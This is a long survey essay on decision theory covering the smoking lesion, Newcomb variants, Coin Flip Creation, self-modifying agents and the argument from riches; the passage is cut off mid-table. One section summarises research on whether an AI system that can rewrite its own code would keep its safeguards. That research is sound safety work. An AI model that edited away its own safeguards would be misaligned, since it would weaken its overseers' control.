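An EDT agent might still smoke if she knew, before deciding, that she followed EDT. Only 20% of EDT followers have the lesion. If she takes 20% as her own probability of having it, whether or not she smokes, then smoking is worth 795,000 and refraining 794,000, so she smokes. But if every EDT follower reasoned this way, everyone would smoke, and the correlation would disappear again. The case therefore requires people to learn which rule they follow only by seeing what they conclude. This is plausible, since few people could say in advance which arguments will persuade them.

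### Ahmed's doubt

Ahmed argued in 2014 that a lesion couldn't work like this. If a lesion caused smoking, its carriers would smoke more than other people whether or not they had heard of it. But someone who hasn't heard of it has no reason to think that smoking is a sign of cancer, so EDT and CDT give her the same advice. A lesion that only made people favour one of these rules would have no effect on whether she smokes. Ahmed concluded that the lesion must cause smoking by some other route, and found the alternative absurd.

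Neal accepts this reasoning for a population in which some people don't know about the lesion, and describes another in which everyone does. At first, people there wrongly believed that smokers got more cancer, though they didn't think smoking was the cause. Those who followed a rule of ignoring such a correlation smoked, and the others didn't. Because the lesion affected which rule people followed, their choices created a real correlation between smoking and cancer. Researchers later confirmed it, and a randomised trial showed that smoking was harmless. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs or desires.

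This also answers the charge that the case is ill-posed. EDT followers refrain because of the correlation, and their refraining sustains it. The story is still very unlikely, as Neal admits, because the lesion has to act on the exact point decision theorists disagree about. But nobody thought the original lesion was realistic, and Ahmed's argument shows only that a realistic one would work differently.

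Eells also set this possibility aside. He thought rationality already settles which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this requires everyone to have found the right decision theory, when the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that many careful people have been wrong about it for decades. Ahmed seems to allow for such a cause in the prisoners' dilemma, where he says two people might share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation", and then neither could predict the result from her own inclinations. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts such a cause for prisoners but rejects it for smokers.

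### Whether to smoke when reasoning is the symptom

Neal argues by analogy that the agent should still smoke. If you noticed that people whose decisions seem good to you get cancer more often than people whose decisions seem bad, perhaps because one gene affects both, you would hardly try to avoid cancer by making decisions you thought were bad.

The comparison is persuasive for someone who already thinks that refraining is a bad decision, but an EDT agent doesn't think that. She can also explain why she smokes when the lesion acts on her desire and refrains when it acts on her decision rule. In the first case she has the bad news before she acts, and in the second she would get it by acting. Neal suspects that people approve of smoking in the original case because they reason causally, and that they find the tickle defence afterwards. That may be true of most people, but it doesn't make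 the EDT agent inconsistent.

Neal also argues that an EDT follower would pay a small sum to find out whether she had the lesion and would then smoke whatever the result, which looks irrational. Whether she would pay depends on whether asking for the test is evidence about her risk of cancer. Suppose the test costs 500 and only EDT followers ask for it. Asking is then as good a sign as refraining from smoking, and her risk is 20.6%. Taking the test and then smoking is worth 794,500, slightly more than the 794,000 for refraining, so she pays. But if asking is no sign either way, her risk is 50% and the same plan is worth only 500,500, so she would refuse the test, even if it were free.

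Either attitude will seem strange to a causal decision theorist. Ahmed answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom only before it. He saw nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two problems.

According to Neal, an FDT agent should smoke in both lesion cases, because neither lesion depends on her decision function. Even if other people run the same function, whether they smoke doesn't affect her health. Following FDT may itself be evidence that she has the lesion, since FDT is one of the rules that recommend smoking. If that evidence puts her probability of having the lesion at 80%, smoking is worth 207,000 and refraining 206,000. She uses the same probability for both options, so the evidence can't change her choice.

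### From the lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal arranges four cases in order: a lesion that acts on desire, a lesion that acts on the decision rule, an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, and Newcomb's problem itself. CDT recommends smoking or taking both boxes in all four. EDT gives the same recommendation in the first case but, in Neal's view, a different one in the other three. Neal hopes that someone who agrees that one should smoke in the first case will find no good reason to reject CDT's recommendation in any later case.

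In the impersonal problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. She estimates what share of a population, say the adults of Toronto, would take one box. If it is more than half, she puts the million in box B for every participant, and otherwise for none. A participant knows only that the share is either 80% or 20%, and at first thinks these equally likely. She regards herself as a typical member of the population, so if she takes one box, the probability that most people would is

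(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But everyone in a given population finds the same thing in box B, so those who take both boxes leave with exactly $1,000 more than those who take one.

For Newcomb's problem itself, Neal describes a predictor who could exist today. The predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, and checks how often earlier people in each category took one box. In one of Neal's examples, a large group contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. A small group contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. If the predictor always forecast the more common choice in each group, she would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate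 about both, she forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. She is then right 77% of the time.

Collecting the data would require some deceit, because the earliest participants have to believe that the predictor is already accurate. She must also keep adjusting the accuracy she announces until it matches the accuracy she achieves. Neal doubts that anyone will ever do this, but it requires no new technology.

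The participants must also remain fairly ignorant. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. A contestant who is one knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that box B is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Someone who doesn't know which category she is in lacks this evidence.

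| | Average for taking one box | Average for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. One-boxers do far better overall only because most of them belong to the small group, where box B is always full. An EDT agent who doesn't know her group uses the bottom row and takes one box.

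Neal thinks people resist taking both boxes here because they can't picture the causes. In the smoking case, the smoker has the lesion or she doesn't, and it is easy to see that smoking is better either way. But in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet, the predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant who knew exactly how these were connected to her choice would take both boxes, whatever the connection was, so Neal argues that she should also take both without knowing. An EDT agent can accept that she would take both if she knew and still take only one when she doesn't. She already abstains from smoking while accepting that she would smoke once she knew whether she had the lesion. Neal's argument won't persuade her unless she can be convinced that such reversals are irrational.

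### What FDT should do about strangers

An FDT agent takes one box when the predictor has modelled her decision function, but this predictor hasn't modelled anyone. Neal sees two possible answers. She may take both boxes, but then FDT fails where CDT does. Or she may take one box by supposing that earlier participants would have chosen differently if her own function had returned something else, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

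Taking both boxes fits the definition of FDT better, because a table of how often people from Toronto took one box neither computes the agent's function nor accurately models it. The payoffs above also look like those in the smoking case. Most two-boxers find box B empty because of the group they belong to, just as most smokers get cancer because of the lesion. An FDT agent who smokes despite the correlation with cancer has the same reason to take both boxes here.

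This weakens the case for FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend partly because its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem. With this predictor, they would do no better than CDT agents. Neal overstates the loss a little, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who builds an accurate model of the agent, and their argument still applies to that predictor. But if real predictors mostly work from statistics, FDT's advantage over CDT will be rarer than their example suggests.

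The other answer goes too far if the agent treats every stranger's choice as depending on hers. Someone who took one box on a whim wasn't computing FDT, and would have done the same whatever FDT returned. But some earlier participants may have run the same function on the same problem, and an FDT agent should treat their choices as depending on its output. Suppose they make up a share *f* of her category, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with a probability equal to the share of people in that category who one-boxed. If the function returns "one box" instead of "both boxes", the chance that box B is full rises by *f*. This is worth *f* × $1,000,000, so she should take one box if *f* is above 0.1%.

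The result is different if the predictor forecasts the majority choice, as in the impersonal problem. The FDT followers then affect the forecast only if there are enough of them to tip the majority. So what FDT recommends against a predictor who uses categories depends on how she turns her data into a forecast and on who is in the data, and the agent may not know either.

Wei Dai made a related point about a puzzle in Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In the puzzle, a study finds that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene. The predictor reads the agent's DNA and fills box B only if she lacks the gene. According to Treutlein, Dai argued that if the predictor had to study people to learn which genes go with which algorithm, agents who follow updateless decision theory could all take one box, and their genes would count as one-boxing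 genes. The genes would then work as an indirect simulation of the algorithm. This argument is correct only if the study included agents who follow that theory.

Counting strangers more loosely leads to odd advice. Neal describes a conscientious voter who supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks that if she votes, other conscientious people probably will too. Under EDT, she should therefore stay home, even if voting would be almost no trouble. Neal offers this as an objection to EDT, but it would apply equally to an FDT agent who treated all those people's choices as depending on her own function.

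| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion acts on desire | Smoke | Smoke, if she knows her desire well enough | Smoke |
| The lesion acts on the decision rule | Smoke | Refrain, if she learns her rule only by deciding | Smoke |
| One forecast for everyone | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take both, unless people running her function could tip the majority |
| A forecast for each category | Take both boxes | Take only box B, if she doesn't know her category | Take both, unless enough people in the data ran her function |

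### Coin Flip Creation

Treutlein removes the study. In Coin Flip Creation, the agent meets Omega, an imaginary being who always predicts correctly and never lies. Omega tells her that it tossed a coin on the day it created her. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and built her to take only that box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and built her to take both boxes. She doesn't know how Omega built this choice into her. It may have given her EDT or CDT, or added one fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary mind.

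An EDT agent takes one box because, if she does, the coin must have landed heads. She values one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,000. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't affect the coin, so she values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, and takes both. FDT also recommends both boxes if its diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision function to the coin, and Treutlein expects Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory to do the same. He thinks EDT is right, because the agent who takes one box gets the million and has no good reason to ignore the evidence her choice provides.

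*No, EDT did not get it right all along*, a reply to Treutlein, denies that this is a decision problem. If the coin landed heads, Omega has made the agent a one-boxer, so she isn't running FDT as it stands, and asking what FDT would do is pointless. If it landed tails, there is no million to win, and FDT correctly recommends taking the $1,000. Treutlein had anticipated the complaint that the agent has no choice, and answered that physics determines everyone's choices, including those in Newcomb's problem. The reply accepts this but argues that the coin determines the agent's procedure here, whereas in Newcomb's problem her procedure determines what the predictor does.

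A commenter on Treutlein's post illustrates the objection with six children, three created after heads and three after tails. Three teachers each take one child of each kind. One teaches CDT, one teaches EDT, and one teaches a logical decision theory such as FDT. Whichever theory a pair is taught, one child takes one box and finds the million, and the other takes both and gets $1,000, so the successful children don't owe their success to EDT. Treutlein replies that the teachers either change how the children decide, which destroys the correlation, or fail to change it because Omega anticipated the teaching.

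That reply saves the story, but then nobody can follow the advice to take one box unless Omega has already arranged for her to do so. Treutlein accepts a similar conclusion for a version in which the coin produces two equally real worlds. An agent who cares equally about her counterparts in both has no reason to prefer either choice, because half of them get the million whatever she does. EDT favours one box only if she cares about which half she is in.

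It is less clear what FDT's relatives recommend. Another commenter argues that an algorithm that takes one box can exist only in the heads world, since Omega would have put a different agent in the tails world. The algorithm's choice therefore determines which world it exists in, and a selfish algorithm should prefer the world with the money. A third commenter argues that the set-up implies that an agent who takes one box finds the million. Under a version of updateless decision theory that searches for such proofs, this is enough for the agent to take one box. Treutlein points out that the same reasoning might make these agents refrain from smoking, and asks what advantage they would then have over policy-level EDT.

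He also describes a second version, in which Omega creates the agent in the same way but then simulates her decision and fills the box according to the result. The coin still determines her choice, and each choice leads to the same payoff as before. But the contents of the box now depend on her function, so an FDT agent would presumably take one box. It seems strange that her choice should change when nothing she could observe has changed. An FDT agent can consistently answer that the two versions differ in what would have happened if her function had returned something else, although Omega has ensured that it never does.

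In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a theory on which what an agent should choose depends on whether she thinks something outside her control has already fixed her choice. Kment starts from one of Ahmed's bets, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. If they rule out her raising her arm, raising it pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. If they don't, raising it loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. CDT recommends raising it, because that is $9 better either way. But if she raises it, the past and the laws didn't rule this out, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did rule out raising it, so she wins $1.

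Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. CDT goes wrong by giving weight to an impossible combination, in which she raises her arm although the past rules it out. On Kment's theory, she should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with the facts she can't affect. This amounts to using EDT supposing that those facts determine her act, using CDT supposing that they don't, and averaging the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each supposition is.

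The theory recommends one-boxing in Coin Flip Creation because the coin determines the choice. Even an agent who doubted Omega's story would one-box if she gave it more than a 0.1% chance of being true, since one-boxing yields $999,000 more than two-boxing if the coin fixed her choice and only $1,000 less if it didn't.

The lesion that acts on the decision rule gives a similar result. It only makes one rule more likely, but other facts about the agent's past may settle what the lesion leaves open. If the cancer rates stay the same when such facts determine her act, refraining is ahead by 587,000 in that case, and smoking is ahead by 1,000 otherwise. Under Kment's theory, she would refrain if she gave determinism more than about a 0.17% chance. Few people are that sure determinism is false, so anyone who thinks it absurd to refrain has a reason to reject the theory, even if it is right about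 the bet.

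## When an agent chooses its own decision procedure

In the last section, a lesion or a coin settled which rule each person followed. Now suppose the smoker can pick her own. She follows EDT, she can see that it will have her give up cigarettes for the sake of good news, and she would rather follow a rule that lets her smoke. But adopting a rule is something she does, so EDT values it as it values any other act:

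V(adopting D) = Σ P(*o* | she adopts D) × U(*o*)

If people with the lesion are more willing than others to adopt rules that allow smoking, adopting such a rule is evidence that an agent has the lesion, and EDT may advise against it. She could choose a rule for choosing rules instead, but she would have to consider whether that choice is also evidence of the lesion. The same question arises if she chooses a rule at a higher level still.

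The regress does end, because she makes the first of these choices with a rule she never chose. If the lesion influences what she does with that rule, every later choice may be evidence of the lesion. If it doesn't, she can bind herself to smoke in one step and learn nothing about her health from having done so.

### How little evidence is enough

Take the lesion that works by causing a desire, and let the agent bind herself before she knows whether the desire will come. "Smoke if the desire comes" is then worth 500 more than "never smoke", provided that her commitment is no evidence about the lesion. Let *s* be her probability of having the lesion if she commits to smoking when the desire comes, and *r* her probability if she commits to never smoking. Leaving aside a tiny effect on her chance of feeling the desire,

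V(commit to smoking) − V(commit to never smoking) = 500 − 980,000 × (*s* − *r*)

She refuses to commit to smoking once *s* − *r* exceeds 500/980,000, or about 0.05 percentage points.

| *s* − *r*, in percentage points | Advantage of committing to smoking |
|---|---|
| 0 | +500 |
| 0.02 | +304 |
| 0.05 | +10 |
| 0.1 | −480 |
| 1 | −9,300 |

Suppose 100,000 people have the lesion and 100,000 don't, and about half of each group commit to smoking. If just 52 more people commit in the first group than in the second, everyone should refuse according to EDT. Chance could easily produce a gap of 200. Researchers would need nearly eight million people in each group to distinguish a real tendency of 52 in 100,000 from chance.

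So the agent has to rely on her own judgment. If she had no idea whether the lesion makes people more or less willing to commit, the two possibilities might cancel out, and she would commit. But she probably does have some idea, because people who are going to love smoking may find a plan to smoke slightly more attractive, even before they feel any craving. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the lesion makes people ten percentage points more likely to commit, and a 99% chance that it has no effect, the expected difference is 0.1 percentage points and she refuses to commit.

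If the stakes were lower, she could reasonably ignore a slight suspicion about her own motives. If avoiding cancer were worth only ten times as much as smoking, she would commit unless the difference exceeded about five percentage points.

### Commitments that carry no news

An agent can try to make her commitment before the hidden cause has acted. Yudkowsky arranges this in Newcomb's Soda, where the agent commits to a flavour of ice cream and an algorithm then assigns the sodas more or less at random. But an early commitment can still be evidence about the hidden cause. Suppose a smoker commits at twenty and the lesion doesn't form until she is forty. If she was born with a gene that will produce the lesion and also makes her careless about her health, her choice at twenty is evidence about her brain at forty. Similarly, the agent's commitment in the soda case would be evidence about her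 soda if the researcher assigned sodas by predicting who would commit to what.

She could also toss a coin to choose her commitment. If it lands heads, a device binds her to smoke if the desire comes, and if it lands tails, the device binds her never to smoke. The result isn't evidence about whether she has the lesion, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. But she has to agree to the toss first, and people with the lesion may be more willing to agree. The toss is worth only 250 more to her than never smoking, so she refuses it if agreeing raises her probability of having the lesion by more than 250/980,000, or about 0.026 percentage points. Randomising halves what she stands to gain, so it also halves the increase in probability she can accept. If someone forces the toss on her, there is no agreement to count as evidence, but then she isn't choosing her own procedure.

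The agent could also commit for reasons that the lesion doesn't affect. Suppose a friend who knows nothing about her health recommends the policy, and she always takes this friend's advice. Her commitment is then no evidence of the lesion, unless the lesion influenced her choice of friend. We can be less confident of this when her reason is a philosophical argument, because the lesion might affect which arguments she finds convincing, or how long she keeps looking for one that lets her smoke.

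She might try the tickle defence again, this time on the choice of whether to commit. Suppose that the argument for committing convinces 60% of people with the lesion and 40% of those without it. If she notices that she is convinced, her probability of having the lesion is 60% before she chooses, and committing does not change it. Now suppose she is only 99% sure that she is convinced, and that committing would raise this to 99.1% while refusing would lower it to 98.9%. Her probability of having the lesion would then be 0.04 percentage points higher if she commits than if she refuses. This difference is just below the threshold, so she commits. If the figures were 80% and 20% instead of 60% and 40%, she would refuse.

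### Robots that try to switch

Demski's robots, which act on tastes they have no access to, face an especially hard version of this problem. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski had said that updateless reasoning doesn't help them. A commenter replied that this depends on what a policy may contain. Demski is right if a robot has to write out a complete program for itself. But if the program may consult the robot's true utilities when it runs, even though the robot can't see them when writing it, all the robots could replace themselves with CDT programs that have this access. If they all do so, switching reveals nothing about any of them. The smoke-lovers smoke, the others refrain, and the commenter thought no robot would have a reason to do anything else.

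The commenter admitted that this wasn't the only equilibrium. In another, the robots that dislike smoking keep EDT, and those that like it switch only some of the time. The commenter blamed this on a quirk of the example, where one type gains by leaving EDT and the other gains exactly nothing.

Demski answered that the second type expects to lose. A robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, so it has to allow for the possibility that its new program will look up its utilities, find a love of smoking, and smoke. By its present tastes, that would be a waste. The size of the loss follows from Demski's payoffs if switching is no evidence of type and a robot that keeps EDT refrains:

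| | Switch to CDT with access to its utilities | Keep EDT and refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45 | −50 |
| Other robot | 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5 | −50 |

The loss of only half a unit is enough to upset the equilibrium. If only smoke-lovers want to switch, then switching is a sign of being a smoke-lover. Let *q* be the probability that a robot that switches is a smoke-lover. Switching is worth −90*q* to a smoke-lover, which is better than −50 only if *q* is below about 56%. If, as before, every robot occasionally tries things at random, the smoke-lovers can switch only about 1.25 times as often as the others before switching stops being worthwhile. They had the same problem with the cigarettes, but here even weaker evidence of being a smoke-lover is enough to make the act not worthwhile.

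A robot that dislikes smoking could avoid the risk by writing that dislike into its successor instead of letting the successor look it up. Demski pointed out that this would be evidence of the robot's tastes, and would probably cancel any reason to switch. Smoke-lovers would also have a motive to copy it. If only robots that dislike smoking wrote in that dislike, a smoke-lover that did the same would conclude that it was safe from the hunter, and it would value that news far more than smoking. Demski also considered programs that look up the utilities in some cases and use written ones in others, but expected any useful version to reveal too much about the robot's motives. The commenter agreed, and added that a robot that doesn't commit itself permanently also can't trust its future self.

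Treutlein's diagnosis of the original case seems to suggest a way to save the proposal. If each robot valued each possibility by the tastes it would then have, both types would value switching at −45 and staying at −50. All the robots would switch, so switching would reveal nothing. Each robot would then act on its own tastes, which didn't happen when Treutlein's correction was applied directly to smoking. But the robots would have to ignore their actual tastes when choosing a program, and Demski designed them so that they can't.

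### Rules that recommend their own replacement

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem would replace her algorithm with one that takes only box B in that problem and is the same in every other case, just as she would accept an offer to bind herself to that choice. Yudkowsky claims more generally that EDT and CDT agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate an agent following timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, on a large class of problems.

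The test has to be restricted to a class of problems. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence that monitors an agent's thoughts will kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes solely by alphabetical order. Choosing the same box to save her daughter doesn't count. Any parent who could edit her own decision rule would add an exception for this case, but that would not show that alphabetical order is a rational way to choose. Yudkowsky therefore counts only problems in which the outcome depends on what an agent decides, whatever reasoning leads her to it. Passing the test also doesn't always show that an agent's rule is a good one, because someone who values causal reasoning above any amount of money will never want to rewrite her rule.

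The smoking lesion problem falls outside Yudkowsky's class because the agent's health depends on the lesion, not on her decision. Yudkowsky observes that in the chewing-gum version, a CDT agent with the harmful gene may wish she had different genes but has no reason to wish she had a different decision rule.

Whether an EDT agent would replace her decision procedure depends on when she gets the choice. In Newcomb's Soda, before the researcher has assigned the sodas, she would rewrite herself to eat vanilla ice cream, just as she would bind herself to eat it. Now suppose she has already drunk the soda, and being willing to rewrite herself is as strong a sign that she drank the vanilla soda as eating vanilla is. She would then keep EDT and eat chocolate, because rewriting herself would be equally bad news. This dependence on timing limits how much an EDT agent could gain from being able to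 choose her procedure.

A CDT agent who rewrites herself doesn't fully become a timeless agent. Suppose she can rewrite herself at 7 a.m. If the predictor will examine her at 8, becoming a one-boxer is worth $979,000 to her. If the predictor examined her at 6, box B is already full or empty, so becoming a one-boxer costs her $1,000, even if the predictor foresaw everything she would do at 7. She will therefore write a rule to take one box if the predictor examined her after the change, and both boxes if it examined her before. Proponents of logical decision theory call this rule "Son-of-CDT".

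Son-of-CDT's choice depends on whether the agent's change to herself can affect the forecast, not just on which came first. Suppose a predictor copies the agent at six, the agent rewrites herself at seven, and the predictor works out at eight what the copy would do. The rewrite has no effect on the copy, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes here too, even though the forecast came after the change.

An agent who can write any rule she likes has no reason to adopt FDT outright, because it loses her $1,000 each time a predictor examined her before the change. She writes in an exception for those cases. If she had to choose between complete theories, she might well choose FDT. Calculated using CDT, FDT gains her $979,000 each time a predictor examines her after the change, so she would adopt it unless she expected more than 979 problems in which the predictor examined her before the change for each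 one in which it examines her afterward.

A related puzzle arises for someone who hasn't yet decided between CDT and FDT. If a predictor can work out what each theory recommends but not which one she will adopt, its forecast doesn't depend on how she decides. So even if she thinks about the choice as an FDT agent would, she has no reason to become someone who takes one box from this predictor. An agent who already followed FDT would have such a reason if the predictor knew she followed it.

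### When updateless agents leave themselves alone

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced a formal framework for comparing whole decision algorithms by their expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove some results of this general kind about updateless agents. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They mainly want to know whether an AI system that can edit its own code would keep its safeguards. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with the same research, describes the wider question as when one intelligence can trust another, including when an agent can trust itself. Demski and colleagues also treat tiling as a demanding test of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in a sense inconsistent.

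In their model, a policy can include acts that modify how the agent will respond to other observations. The policy's "effective" version, written eff(π), is the outward behaviour that results once all the modifications have worked. Their central assumption, Policy Fairness, is that only this behaviour affects a policy's expected utility:

V(π) = V(eff(π))

The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in the later version of Dai's theory. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it and achieves just as much. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

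Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. The agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust or distrust, and no realistic agent could work out all its responses in advance. They think a good theorem should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do.

The second theorem is therefore about Dai's first version, which chooses each response separately. Such an agent can get stuck choosing the worse option. Suppose an experimenter has it press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other turn, it will press red on this one, and it would then do better to modify itself. The second theorem excludes such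 cases by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. Given this assumption and Policy Fairness, the agent again has no reason to modify itself. By the paper's own account, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the agent's trust in itself rests only on an unsupported belief that its decisions are good.

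The third theorem does more. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule, and it reasons from this that modifying itself can't help. In return the theorem needs stronger assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act changes exactly one other response and can't force any further modification.
- Such an act is worth as much as pretending to perform it while already being set to give the changed response.
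- Learning that it will make the best unmodified choice in one situation doesn't change what the agent thinks is best in another.
- The agent expects its own best choice to be worth as much as if it already knew which choice that was.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They also admit that the proof has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, which needs careful handling to avoid contradiction. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper that removes an artificial feature of the first paper's model, a special class of self-modifying acts that always worked. In the new model, any act might disrupt the agent's reasoning.

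An updateless agent also needs some set of beliefs by which to judge its policies. Demski and colleagues worry that an agent with limited time to think may start with nearly arbitrary beliefs, and they use a version of counterfactual mugging to illustrate when they would like it to learn. A predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, but it sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice results it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to decide in the same way when to use what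 it learns by thinking, but they haven't yet worked out how.

Policy Fairness assumes away part of the regress in the smoker's case. Consider two people who will both smoke if the desire comes, one because she has always followed a rule that allows it and the other because she rewrote herself. Policy Fairness requires the lesion to be equally likely in both. If it were a tenth of a percentage point less likely in the second, an EDT agent would value rewriting herself at an extra 980. She would be managing the news through her choice of procedure alone, since her behavior would stay the same.

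There are also practical reasons to doubt the assumption. Suppose someone programs an AI today to cooperate with strangers a thousand years from now. Her decision is evidence mainly about what other people do. If she instead lets the AI decide then, with vastly more computing power than she has, its decision is evidence mainly about what other advanced AIs do. Even if the AI cooperates in both cases, its cooperation is evidence about different agents. A defender of the theorems can reply that they were meant only to check that a theory gives sensible results in easy cases. That seems a reasonable standard for early results, but the smoking lesion may not be an easy case.

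Even when Policy Fairness holds, the theorems don't imply that the smoker should smoke. Like policy-level EDT, they condition on the agent's having a certain policy. Suppose that having the policy "smoke if the desire comes" is a sign of the lesion, however one came to have it. Then "never smoke" is the best policy by her own standards, and no modification can improve on it. She gives up cigarettes, and her procedure passes the test of self-endorsement, so a causal decision theorist who thinks she is making a mistake needs another way to show it.

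### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski has since given another argument for updateless choice. Some philosophers think that act-level and policy-level rules don't conflict, because one is for judging acts and the other is for judging policies. Demski objects that an agent is more than a single decision. An agent's decisions largely serve the same ends, just as an animal's teeth, skin and heart work together to keep it alive, so good advice shouldn't make them conflict. On this view, it counts against a rule if the agent's earlier self would pay to prevent its later self from following it.

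An agent can resist this argument if she cares only about how things go in the world she is actually in and thinks that finding out which world this is tells her something about what to value. She would then have partly different aims if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails. Demski accepts that such an agent could refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being in conflict with herself.

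Demski also proposes a stricter test for decision procedures. We should imagine an agent using the procedure in the problem, and criticise the procedure only if the beliefs we gave the agent turn out to be accurate. By this standard, the usual smoking lesion problem doesn't test CDT, because CDT agents all smoke and so the correlation disappears among them. It also disappears among EDT agents, who all refrain. Demski replies to Lewis's objection about partly rational agents that nobody designing an agent would build in such a flaw, but grants that real agents are often badly mistaken and that a fuller theory would have to explain how they learn.

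Thinking like a designer makes the smoker's choice look easier than it is, because being given a rule by a designer is no evidence that she has the lesion. If she picks the same rule for herself, her picking it may be evidence that she does.

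## Which choosers end up better off, and how to measure it

How well a rule's followers do also depends on whether they chose the rule or were given it. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides agree that one-boxers leave with far more money, but they disagree about whether this is any evidence that one-boxers choose well.

### The argument from riches

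Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument by Ahmed and Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb problems, taking one box brings a higher average return than taking both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. The first two steps of their argument are hard to deny, so a two-boxer has to reject the inference from a group's average to the merits of an act. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that if an act's "return" means its expected value given that one performs it, then saying that rational agents maximise their return assumes EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers get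 rich, and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose rationally.

Causal decision theorists explain one-boxers' wealth differently. In Wells's illustration, an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for anyone who has blue eyes. Suppose most blue-eyed people take only that box, while most other people also take a second box containing $1,000. The blue-eyed people end up far richer because of their eye color, and those who leave the second box give up $1,000 without gaining anything. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a neural property that most one-boxers have. On this view, one-boxers get rich because they have the property, whether or not their choice is a good one.

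Gibbard and Harper gave the original version of this reply. Lewis endorsed it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that a good enough predictor can ensure that irrationality is "richly pre-rewarded". But he admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this description, and he concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

The eye-colour case shows that wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but it is less like Newcomb's problem than it seems. Wells notes that EDT also tells people to take both boxes in the eye-colour case, because they know their own eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, people don't know what their own scans show.

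Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks a defence of two-boxing, the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own, but a bystander would have made her act the same way if she had been about to do otherwise. On the usual view, the bystander deprives her of opportunities. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this view can't use this defence of two-boxing. People who reject the usual view can still use it.

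### People as found and people assigned

Medical researchers who wanted to know whether smoking was worthwhile would assign it at random rather than just compare people who happen to smoke with people who don't. In the lesion population, these methods give opposite answers. Under the simple comparison, people who refrain are far ahead. If a coin toss decides who smokes, half of each group has the lesion, and smokers come out 1,000 ahead.

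In Newcomb's problem, the results of randomly assigning people to take one box or both depend on whether the assignment comes before or after the prediction. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives people a disposition to take one box or both before the predictor examines them. The predictor detects the disposition, so one-boxers do as well as they would without the experiment. Suppose instead that half the people are naturally disposed to take one box, so half the opaque boxes are full, and that a coin toss determines what each person takes after the predictor has left. One-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

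| How people come to choose | Smoke | Refrain | Take both boxes | Take box B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 207,000 | 794,000 | 11,000 | 990,000 |
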